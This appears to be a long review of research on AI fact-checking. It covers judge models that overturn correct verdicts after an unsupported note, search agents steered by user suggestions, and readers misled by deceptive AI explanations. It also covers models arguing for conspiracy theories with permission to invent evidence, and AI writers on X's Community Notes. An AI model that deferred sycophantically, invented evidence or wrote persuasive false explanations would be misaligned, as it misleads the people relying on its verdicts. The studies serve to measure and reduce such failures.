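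In this experiment, the tilt remained possible. The affected claims lost an average of 2.3 of their eight supporting passages, and the supporting prompt still moved verdicts towards "supported". But the documents retrieved with the balanced prompt resembled those for the refuting prompt more than those for the supporting one, so Llama may already favour refutation when prompted for a balanced fact-check. Devasier found a similar lean in LLaDA, which followed 85.6% of the refuting explanations it was given but only 26.6% of the supporting ones.

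Overall accuracy would barely show such a bias. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) groups 214,646 published fact-checks by rating: 76.3% of the claims were rated false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. A system that got every true claim in that collection wrong would lose only 4.3 points of accuracy, so developers need to report accuracy on true claims separately.

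### Judges with tools and a false note

Brown and colleagues studied models that judge whether another AI system, an agent, completed its task. The judge receives a record of everything the agent did and can inspect the result by querying a database, running tests or opening web pages. Developers use these judges because a grader that can check the work should be more reliable than one that only reads the record.

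The researchers had four models judge about 980 pieces of work from five datasets. Each model judged each item three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then judged the item three more times with a note in its prompt that contradicted this verdict. The note gave no evidence. Because the datasets come with their own checks of whether a task succeeded, the researchers could tell when the note had turned a right verdict into a wrong one:

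| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned, all datasets | Correct verdicts overturned, web research only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 41 of 113 (36%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 7 of 109 (6%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 15 of 107 (14%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 30 of 110 (27%) |

The 40% figure is Opus's average with each dataset weighted equally. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note, at 76.3%, but would have been the least accurate, at 47.0%, if every note had been false. Sonnet's low overall rate may make it look better than it is, because Sonnet had produced the work in two of the datasets, including the largest.

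These judges mostly graded agents' work on software, files and databases, rather than checking public claims. The web research tasks come closest to fact-checking, because the judge used web pages to decide whether an agent's answer to a research question met a list of requirements. That is still different from weighing a politician's statement against disputed evidence. Files and database rows are easier to check than most public claims, yet Qwen changed 36 of its 47 correct verdicts on the database tasks.

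Stating a conclusion influenced the judge far more than asking it to check one. Confident statements did more harm than tentative ones, but even tentative ones overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

On four of the five datasets, notes saying the work had failed did more harm than notes saying it had succeeded. In web research, the failure notes overturned 53% of correct verdicts and the success notes overturned 14%. The exception was a set of software repairs, and Brown and colleagues suspect the reason is that passing tests are hard to dismiss. If fact-checking models behave similarly, as Llama's refusals suggest, they will find it harder to resist a wrong "false" verdict on a true claim than a wrong "true" verdict on a false one.

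### Three ways of getting it wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts by comparing the judge's work with and without the note. Three people labelled 97 of them:

- In 73%, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion, and then changed its verdict to match the note. The paper calls this over-trust.
- In 18%, it searched less thoroughly than before and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.
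- In 9%, it invented evidence, or a requirement that the task did not contain.

A panel of language models classified the errors in a larger sample that also covered other kinds of rating. It attributed 75% of Opus's errors and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust, while the errors of the other two judges were spread more evenly across categories. The panel agreed with the human labels only 74% of the time and classified errors as invention too often, so the human figures are more reliable.

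In one case of over-trust, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge counted the records, checked samples, found everything in order, and passed the work with a stated confidence of 0.99. It ran the same checks when given the note, but failed the work with a confidence of 0.70. It wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success but that it deferred to the expert.

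An expert's opinion is evidence, so some deference from the judge is reasonable, and we can calculate how much with the earlier formula for weighing a checker's verdict. If a judge is 99% sure of success, hearing "failed" from a reviewer who is right 95% of the time should raise its estimated chance of failure from 1% to about 16%. To justify 70%, the reviewer would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. A model's stated confidence is not a dependable probability, but the gap between 16% and 70% is too wide for that to matter much.

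The judge can also interpret the evidence to fit the note. In a web research task, an agent described an instrument in the Metropolitan Museum as a huqin. The museum's record calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. In one run without the note, the judge called this a minor inaccuracy and passed the answer. With the note, it found the same record and the same fact about huqins, but called the description factually incorrect and failed the answer. The case was borderline, since one of the three runs without the note also failed the answer.

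Mismatches between reasoning and verdict also occur without any note, and software can catch some of them. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes five claims for which a model's reasoning led to "refuted" but its verdict field read "supported". Comparing the verdict with the model's assessment of each passage exposed all five. The same comparison should catch the database case, where the judge's findings contradict its verdict, but it would miss the huqin case because the judge's assessment changed there too.

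Longer investigations did not reliably protect the judges from the stated verdict. The two Claude judges were somewhat more likely to give in to it when they had taken more steps, while the other two were somewhat less likely. These correlations are weak and don't show that investigating causes a judge to give in, since difficult items probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt.

### When deferring to the note helps

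When a judge's own verdict was wrong, the contradicting note was right, and judges often followed it then too. Opus corrected 150 of its mistakes this way. Whether its deference does more good than harm therefore depends on how often notes are right. Let *a* be the share of notes that are right, *H* the number of wrong verdicts that right notes would correct, and *D* the number of correct verdicts that false notes would overturn. Then:

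change in correct verdicts = *a* × *H* − (1 − *a*) × *D*

This is zero when *a* = *D* / (*D* + *H*). The formula assumes that a note has no effect when it agrees with the judge, and that notes are as likely to be wrong on items the judge gets right as on items it gets wrong.

| Judge | *D* | *H* | Share of notes that must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 | 150 | 66% |
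| GPT-OSS 120B | 196 | 120 | 62% |
| Qwen3 235B | 169 | 126 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 | 81 | 49% |

The accuracy of Opus would rise from 76% to about 89% if the notes came from a professional whose verdicts were right 95% of the time, and to about 80% if they came from a classifier that was right 75% of the time. The headline figure of 40% applies only when the note is false, and does not measure how often that would happen.

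However, a corrected verdict does not necessarily rest on better reasons. By the panel's count, the judge had done a useful new check in only about a third of the corrections. In one of these, the note led Sonnet to find an archived copy of a blocked web page, which showed that a film was missing from a director's published list of picks. In 29% of the corrections, the judge deferred and happened to be right, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

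Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to a stated outcome | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's earlier runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that reviews verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

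The simplest remedy, an instruction, worked best against false notes, but it also prevented more than half of the corrections. By the same arithmetic, if a judge gets three-quarters of its own verdicts right, roughly as Sonnet did, the instruction improves accuracy only when fewer than about 68% of the notes are right. If the notes were a fact-checker's verdicts, it would probably make the final labels less accurate. The researchers also knew what kind of note they were defending against when they wrote the instruction, so it may work less well against other kinds.

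*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Models adopt a claim more readily when the prompt describes its source as reliable, and the paper warns that training them not to could make them less responsive to context in general. A remedy for fact-checking would have to make the model defer less the stronger its evidence is, and none of the four does this.

### Where the verdict enters

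The results probably differ because the slant entered at different points. In Bakke and Heggelund's system, it affected only the search. The final model saw the claim and ten questions with answers, but no indication of which way the passages had leaned. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the judge model that gave the verdict could read the note, whether it appeared in the record of the agent's work or with the judge's instructions. The note had less effect when it appeared in the record.

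The results are also closer than they look. With the supporting prompt, HerO's "refuted" verdicts fell from 334 to 314, a net loss of 6%, and the number of verdicts that changed must be at least that large. The false notes overturned 11% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, which is not much more. The studies differ in other ways too. Bakke and Heggelund used one small model and gave every claim the same slant, so the slant often agreed with the verdict HerO would have reached anyway, whereas Brown and colleagues always contradicted the judge.

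A slanted search can seriously harm the result in other conditions. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested models on questions about fictional people and events, so that they could not answer from memory. Each small document collection contained three documents supporting the right answer and three supporting a wrong one. In one condition, the user suggested the wrong answer, admitted being unsure, and asked the model to check. The researchers recorded whether the search returned a document supporting the right answer and whether the model opened it.

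| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Right evidence appeared, without → with the suggestion | Model opened it, without → with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% |

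When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. The two GPT models made errors mostly because they stopped finding the right evidence. When Luna did open that evidence, it gave the suggested wrong answer in only 12% of cases. Haiku, GLM and MiniMax found the right evidence about as often as they did without the suggestion, and mostly opened it, but still gave more wrong answers. When Xiao and Yu told MiniMax to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis, it opened more of that evidence, but its accuracy fell by another 10.5 points.

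Keeping the verdict from the final judge protects the result only if the search still finds evidence against that verdict. HerO's search did, since most of the retrieved documents stayed the same whichever way the passages leaned. Luna wrote its own queries and put the suggested name in 79% of them, up from 14%. The search tool matched words, so it returned pages about that name. Part of Luna's loss may therefore come from the crude search tool rather than from a preference for agreeing with the user.

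HerO's final model may also have benefited from receiving all its evidence at once. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the order of the documents affected most models when they had to search, but had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models when the prompt contained all the evidence. The two tasks differed in difficulty, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

Both 2026 studies tested Sonnet 4.6. In one, a tentative suggestion with a request to check did no measurable harm. In the other, which involved web research, a note asserting the outcome overturned 27% of the model's correct verdicts. The tasks differed, but the results fit the finding that assertions do more damage than requests to check.

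Asking a model to explain a stated verdict is more like the note than the slanted search, because the verdict is in the model's input when it writes the explanation. Gathering the evidence beforehand, however neutrally, does not remove the verdict's influence.

### An experiment that would test this

To confirm the reconciliation, researchers would have to vary the two stages separately on the same claims. They could run HerO's search on AVeriTeC three times, with passages that support the claim, refute it or weigh both sides. They would then give the evidence from each run to the same judge under three prompts, stating no verdict, the right verdict or the wrong one, for a total of nine combinations per claim.

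A test of this would need to count every verdict that changed, not just the totals, and report true and false claims separately. Repeated runs of the same combination would show how many verdicts change by chance. The judge should be an ordinary instruction-tuned model not trained specifically on AVeriTeC, so that a tendency to answer "refuted" isn't mistaken for resistance to the stated verdict.

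If the reconciliation is right, telling the judge the wrong verdict will change many verdicts even when the evidence stays the same, and swapping the evidence will change few. If swapping the evidence changes just as many verdicts, HerO's steadiness probably came from its training or from errors that cancelled out. Further runs should let the model write its own search queries after seeing the verdict. Xiao and Yu's results suggest that, for some models, this would do as much damage as showing the verdict to the judge.

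## What readers believe after reading an explanation written to order

The experiments described so far measured what models write and which verdicts they reach. A wrong explanation misleads the public only if readers believe it, and researchers have tested whether they do, using headlines, trick claims, medical disputes and conspiracy theories.

### Headlines and "This is false because..."

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing how explanations written in response to "Explain why the claim is false" affect readers. They gave GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, a true or false news headline and had it complete either "This is FALSE because..." or "This is TRUE because...". The prompt also included 12 sample explanations from PolitiFact's reports so that GPT-3 could imitate a fact-checker's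 style.

GPT-3 wrote five explanations for the right label and five for the wrong one for each of 40 headlines. A program ranked them, favouring text that was close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words. The researchers fact-checked the top-ranked explanations, judged their logic, and kept 28 headlines, each with one explanation for each label. Readers saw only this selection, and a system's unedited explanations would be weaker. The explanations for right and wrong labels did not differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

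One false headline read "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2". GPT-3 justified the verdict "TRUE" by saying that the organisation had announced a national bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with a stop in Raleigh. The detail makes the explanation sound like reporting, but even a real bus tour would not show that anyone had announced an Abort-a-Palooza.

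In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), American participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw AI feedback after each, and could then change their rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. Some participants saw only a label, and others also saw an explanation. The results for headlines come from 589 people and 11,780 ratings, the figures given in this published version. The preprint's totals of 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings also include a parallel experiment on trivia.

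The trivia set contains at least one mistake. Black boxes are bright orange, but the preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes an explanation that gives the correct color as deceptive.

| Effect on belief (five-point scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of an explanation for the wrong label | +0.32 | −0.72 |

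Every participant got feedback on every headline, so these figures probably compare wrong labels with right ones rather than with no label. For both kinds of headline, the explanation added a little over 40% to the effect of the label. Most of the damage came from the label, so a publisher who printed the same wrong verdicts without explanations would avoid only about 30% of it. The effects were also larger for true headlines, which are the ones mislabeled when a template says "false" by default.

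The titles of both versions make the stronger claim that explanations for wrong labels persuade people more than explanations for right ones. Ratings moved further after the wrong ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that someone who already leans towards the right answer has little room to move further that way and plenty of room to move back. The researchers also had not registered this comparison in advance.

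### Bad logic protected readers in one direction only

Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if the label had to be right whenever the explanation was true. The bus tour explanation is invalid by this definition. When GPT-3 argued that a false headline was true, readers believed the headline 0.35 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one.

The researchers found no significant difference when the explanation argued that a true headline was false. If readers had discounted bad arguments against true headlines, they should have believed those headlines more, but the estimate (−0.31) was in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that readers' sense of logic protects their belief in true claims from explanations that call them false.

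Checking an explanation's logic gives readers limited protection, because a valid argument can start from an invented fact, such as the confirmation date LLaDA gave for Amy Coney Barrett.

The readers one might expect to resist did not do so either. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no detectable difference. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a wrong label alone, but the extra effect of the explanation did not depend on trust. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading an explanation for the wrong label.

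### Explanations compared with search results

Danry's readers had nothing to check an explanation against. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave some of their readers the evidence. They divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims from FoolMeTwice, a game in which players write claims to fool one another. Half the claims were true.

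ChatGPT wrote the explanations from ten Wikipedia passages. For the ordinary explanation, it received an open prompt, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. For the two-sided explanation, it received two opposed prompts, as in G-Defense. One was "explain in a short paragraph why the claim is true", and the other replaced "true" with "false".

| What readers saw | Accuracy, all claims | When ChatGPT's own verdict was right | When it was wrong |
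|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

(The two approximate figures combine the last two columns, weighted by ChatGPT's 78% accuracy.)

Readers were nearly as accurate overall with explanations as with passages, and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen only the claim. Showing the passages next to the explanation did not solve this. Readers took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read both, but they got 43% right when the explanation was wrong, against 54% with the passages alone. With 16 people in each group, that gap is uncertain, but it does not support the idea that a publisher can make a doubtful explanation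 safe by linking to its sources.

Two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 21 points where the ordinary explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right. Which is better therefore depends on *q*, the share of ordinary explanations that defend the right verdict. The ordinary explanation comes out ahead when

14 × *q* > 21 × (1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 60%. By the same method, an ordinary explanation beats the passages when *q* is above about 70%. ChatGPT was past both thresholds, although the samples are small and readers might behave differently with a source they knew to be poor. Two-sided explanations never did significantly better than the passages.

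Readers' comments help explain the mixed result. In 42% of cases they chose the side with the better argument, which fails when the model writes a convincing argument for the wrong side. One false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third when asked why the claim was true, but gave his real rank, fifth, when asked why it was false. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from these explanations which rank is correct.

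In another 27% of cases, readers noticed that both texts supported the same answer and treated that as a clue. ChatGPT had either failed to argue for the wrong answer or written a supposed argument for it that conceded it was wrong. A single prompt that states the verdict produces only one text, so readers can't make this comparison.

### One adviser with an assigned side, or two

Research on *debate*, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, usually compares it with a single AI adviser that the experimenters assign to one side, right or wrong. That adviser is a closer match to the verdict-stating prompt. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on 121 claims about COVID-19. Their 68 participants, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half sceptical, judged a claim, spent three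 rounds questioning either one GPT-4o adviser or two opposed ones, and judged it again. The advisers had reference sources and cited them.

| | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing the right side | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing the wrong side | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers, one on each side | 63% | 70% |

The first two rows are calculated from the finer breakdown that Rahman and colleagues report. The 37% is close to the 35% that Si's readers managed with wrong explanations, despite a newer model, a different subject and the chance to ask questions. When participants started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, 49.3% kept it, and 39.5% of those with mainstream views did.

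Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate beats the single adviser by ten points, which is correct for their design, where the adviser argued the right side about half the time. Fact-check verdicts are right more often than that. If readers responded in the same way whatever the source's record, their accuracy with one adviser would be 84% × *q* + 37% × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of cases in which the adviser argues the right side. This exceeds debate's 70% once *q* passes about 70%. Readers' accuracy would be about 82% with an adviser defending a professional's verdicts that are right 95% of the time, but 72%, hardly better than with debate, if the verdicts came from a classifier that is right 75% of the time.

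When the verdicts are usually right, then, one-sided explanations serve readers better on average than even-handed arguments. But on the claims where the verdict is wrong, the one-sided explanation leaves most readers with a false belief, and many of them had the right answer before they read it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific topics. The study recruited 507 people for five conditions, and each person saw only one exchange. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser, again assigned to either side, barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With about 100 people in each condition, the final nine-point gap could be due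 to chance. The study is good evidence that debate helps readers, but weaker evidence that it helps them more than a single adviser does.

### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In the largest of these experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory in a conversation with them, and participants rated their belief again.

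| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | How often it complied when told to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% |

Without the instruction about accuracy, and with the researchers' explicit permission to invent evidence, the models moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. In the first of the four studies, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, participants rated the model's arguments as stronger and the model as more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Shifts of 40 points or more were more common when the model argued against the theory (16% of participants)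 than when it argued for it (7%).

GPT-5.2 was the exception, complying with only 21% of requests to argue for a theory. It mostly argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This shows that a current model can be built to object, although these requests asked it to mislead much more openly than "Explain why the claim is false" does.

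Telling GPT-4o to argue accurately cut its effect on belief by more than half when it was asked to argue for the theories. This was partly because it complied less often, and belief dropped by 14.4 points in the conversations where it did not comply. Even when it complied, its effect was only 64% of what it had been without the instruction. The instruction hardly changed how persuasively it argued against the theories, which suggests that a similar line in a fact-checking prompt would make explanations of correct verdicts only slightly less persuasive.

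Checking the model's statements for accuracy would not catch every misleading explanation. In the first three studies by Costello and colleagues, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations where the model's statements were most accurate. The model had selected true facts and left out their context, as in the Sphinx example.

This experiment provides only limited evidence about fact-checks. Participants had chosen theories they were undecided about, and they had a conversation instead of reading a paragraph. Automated checks rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so a model arguing against one was nearly always right. The experiment therefore can't show how well these models would talk people out of believing something true.

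It is also unclear what the ratings measure. *Just the Facts* (2026), which varies the design of such dialogues, points out that participants in the original version rated an AI-written summary of their belief, and that this summary often included their own evidence. Someone who conceded one bad reason might therefore lower the rating while still holding the belief. The same ambiguity could arise when a fact-check disputes one detail of a compound claim.

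The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first study, a second conversation corrected the model's false statements, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But these participants received their correction straight away and from the same source, while someone who reads a wrong fact-check may never see a correction.

### Whether an explanation helps readers spot an error

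In the experiment by Si and colleagues, readers who resisted wrong explanations mostly did so because the text contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Readers who depend on such contradictions will catch fewer wrong explanations as models contradict themselves less often.

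Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, proposed a measure of how well an explanation lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call *error verifiability*. They first have a rater judge each answer without its explanation. This gives four groups: right answers that the rater judged correctly, right answers that the rater misjudged, and the same two for wrong answers. Raters then judge the answers with the explanations, and the score is the plain average of their accuracy in the four groups:

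*v* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4

A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, too small to show that the explanations did harm, but they gave these students little help.

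The broader results come from language models acting as raters, which agreed with the students only moderately well. Across five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to write explanations with lower verifiability, mainly because their errors were harder to spot. Training can also make errors harder to spot. After developers trained Tulu 3.1 8B on people's preferences between replies, raters' accuracy at catching the hardest of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues think such training makes all replies more fluent, including the wrong ones.

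On factual questions, having a stronger model check each statement and mark the doubtful ones in the text raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The improvement came from new information, which an explainer working only from a label does not have. Rewriting the explanations in simpler or more formal language did not consistently help, and neither did adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident.

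These models had chosen their own answers. Nobody seems to have measured error verifiability for explanations of an assigned verdict.

Readers' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such a measure. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, showed 406 crowdworkers and journalists news items with an AI system's truth rating. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with explanations that people had written, drawing on the fact-checking site Snopes. Both kinds of added information made the system seem clearer and more useful. Median accuracy was higher with the written explanations, but individual results varied much more, and the researchers conclude that explanations do not consistently improve performance and can make people overconfident. If explanations by professionals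 have this effect, a publisher can't assume that generated ones work because readers are satisfied with them.

### The person who edits the explanation

A fact-checker who asks a model for a draft is also its first reader, and working on the draft may affect the checker's own judgement. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz had people read a patient's case history and explain why a later event, such as a suicide, might have happened. Those who explained an event then rated it as more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Hirt and Markman found in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) that the effect shrank when people also explained a different outcome.

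An editor who tightens an argument for "false" does some of the same work as someone who writes the argument from scratch, but less of it. If the effect carries over to editing, the editor would be more confident in the verdict after an hour of improving the explanation, despite having seen no new evidence for it. No experiment appears to have tested this with fact-checkers, but researchers could do so simply by asking them how sure they are of a verdict before and after they edit a draft that defends it.

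## AI fact-check writers in public use

Language models now write many of the fact-checks that people read on X (formerly Twitter). X publishes the proposed notes and their ratings, so outsiders can study what happens when models write corrections every day for a real audience.

X's Community Notes programme began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes with sources about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The scoring algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A note generally needs at least ten ratings to be shown and at least five to be rejected. Most notes are neither shown nor rejected. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one.

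On September 2, 2025, X admitted the first AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the system from inside the company. Members of the public can build a program that receives posts from X and submits notes, which X labels as AI-generated. Human volunteers still do all the rating. X limits how many notes a program can submit each day according to its hit rate:

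hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes submitted

A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. This limit discourages careless notes, but it depends on how often a writer's notes are approved, not on whether they are accurate.

AI writers soon became a large part of X's Community Notes. In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes shown each day, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* report *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the visible notes by itself.

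### Posts that arrive under suspicion

A fact-checking system can presuppose a verdict even if its prompts never state one, because people may have questioned the posts before the model sees them. AI writers can choose only from feeds of posts that users have already questioned, either by pressing a button that requests a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The narrowest feed contains posts with several formal requests, and the broadest contains posts with a single indirect sign of doubt.

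That suspicion is weak evidence that a post is misleading. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 posts that had each received at least five requests. GPT-4.1 estimated how misleading each post was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.43. These scores are only a model's estimates, but they suggest that many of the posts were not clearly misleading.

Users' suspicion of a particular post can change how the model reads it only if the prompt includes information from their requests. The Community Writer gives one of its two writing models a prompt that lists the links users most often submitted with their requests. Users choose those links to show why the post is misleading, so the model starts with evidence from one side.

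*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that all 31,464 AI notes in its data from September 2025 to March 2026 labelled the post misleading. The figure for human notes was 82.4%, because people can also submit notes saying a post is accurate. R Street attributes the difference to X's interface, which it says doesn't let AI writers submit "not misleading" notes.

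X's documentation contradicts this. *Create a Community Note* requires each note to be classified as either "misinformed_or_potentially_misleading" or "not_misleading", and an X quickstart guide also describes both options. X may have added the second option after R Street's study, or the interface may not work as documented. It seems more likely that the people who run AI writers don't ask them for "not_misleading" notes.

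The 100% figure also doesn't show that the models called every post misleading, because a writer that judges a post accurate usually submits nothing, so that judgement never enters the public data. But every submitted note does argue against a post, and Llama almost never refused to write that kind of argument in the earlier search experiment.

### A published prompt

Nathan Young and a lead developer built the program that wrote the first AI note X showed to the public. Young describes how it works in *World's First AI Community Note*, which includes the full prompt. The program sends a post to Perplexity, a search service built on language models, then gives the results to Claude Sonnet 4. Claude decides whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes it.

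Under this prompt, Claude must determine whether a post "contains inaccuracies that require additional context". The prompt is open, because Claude can conclude that the post has no such inaccuracies. The reply must include one of four statuses. Two are for leaving the post alone, either because it is not significantly wrong or because it is not missing context. The other two are for correcting the post, one with a trustworthy source to cite and one without. None of the four fits a post that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

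Other parts of the prompt favour a correction. The opening sentence also includes an instruction to write the note, and the reply template calls for context about "the most important inaccurate claim", which presupposes that there is one. The prompt's instructions put the status first, but its template puts the reasoning first, so Claude may or may not commit to a verdict before giving its reasons.

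One instruction forbids Claude to mention a lack of evidence or reports unless the linked source does. In the prompt's example, about rumours in August 2025 that President Trump had died, the bad note calls the rumours false, while the good one states only that Trump was seen golfing on August 29, according to Reuters. The reason given in the prompt is that no one can be sure the rumours are false, whereas the public appearance is on record.

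An example shows why the rule makes sense. Suppose 50 of 100 posts describe real events and 50 describe invented ones, and the search finds reports for 30 of the real events and none of the invented ones. A writer that calls the other 70 posts false will be wrong about 20 of them, or 29%. The error rate would be higher for breaking news because the search would miss more real events.

The instruction wasn't enough. Young remarks in a footnote that the note writer "loves to say that something didn't happen" despite seeing only a small sample of research. After the program produced too many poor notes, Young added three filters, also run by Claude Sonnet 4. They check whether the original post was sarcastic or rhetorical, whether the note describes what happened rather than what didn't, and whether the note makes a significant correction or mostly agrees with the post.

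The last filter suggests that Claude sometimes wrote a "correction" for a post it agreed with, even though the prompt had a status for accurate posts. Young gives no counts, and the remark about denials is a developer's impression. That impression fits what one would expect of a model looking for an error, since it can easily mistake an empty search result for one. But Young did not compare this prompt with a more neutral one, so the task's framing may not be the cause.

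The ban on denials also has a drawback. Often no record exists that a note could cite against an invented quotation or event. If no source has debunked it, a writer that follows Young's rule can't correct it.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters, whom they grouped by the political leaning that X's algorithm infers from past ratings. On average, raters in all three groups found the AI notes helpful more often:

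| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker argue that timing distorts this comparison. Their AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI one. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the median human note had 51 ratings, while the median AI note had 22. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a late note can miss the threshold even if most of its raters like it.

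When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, X showed 21.58% of the AI notes and 22.79% of the human ones. Timing could therefore explain most of the original gap. Only 190 AI notes had a match this close, so the true difference could still be several points in either direction. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 versus 0.18.

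### A separate step for the verdict

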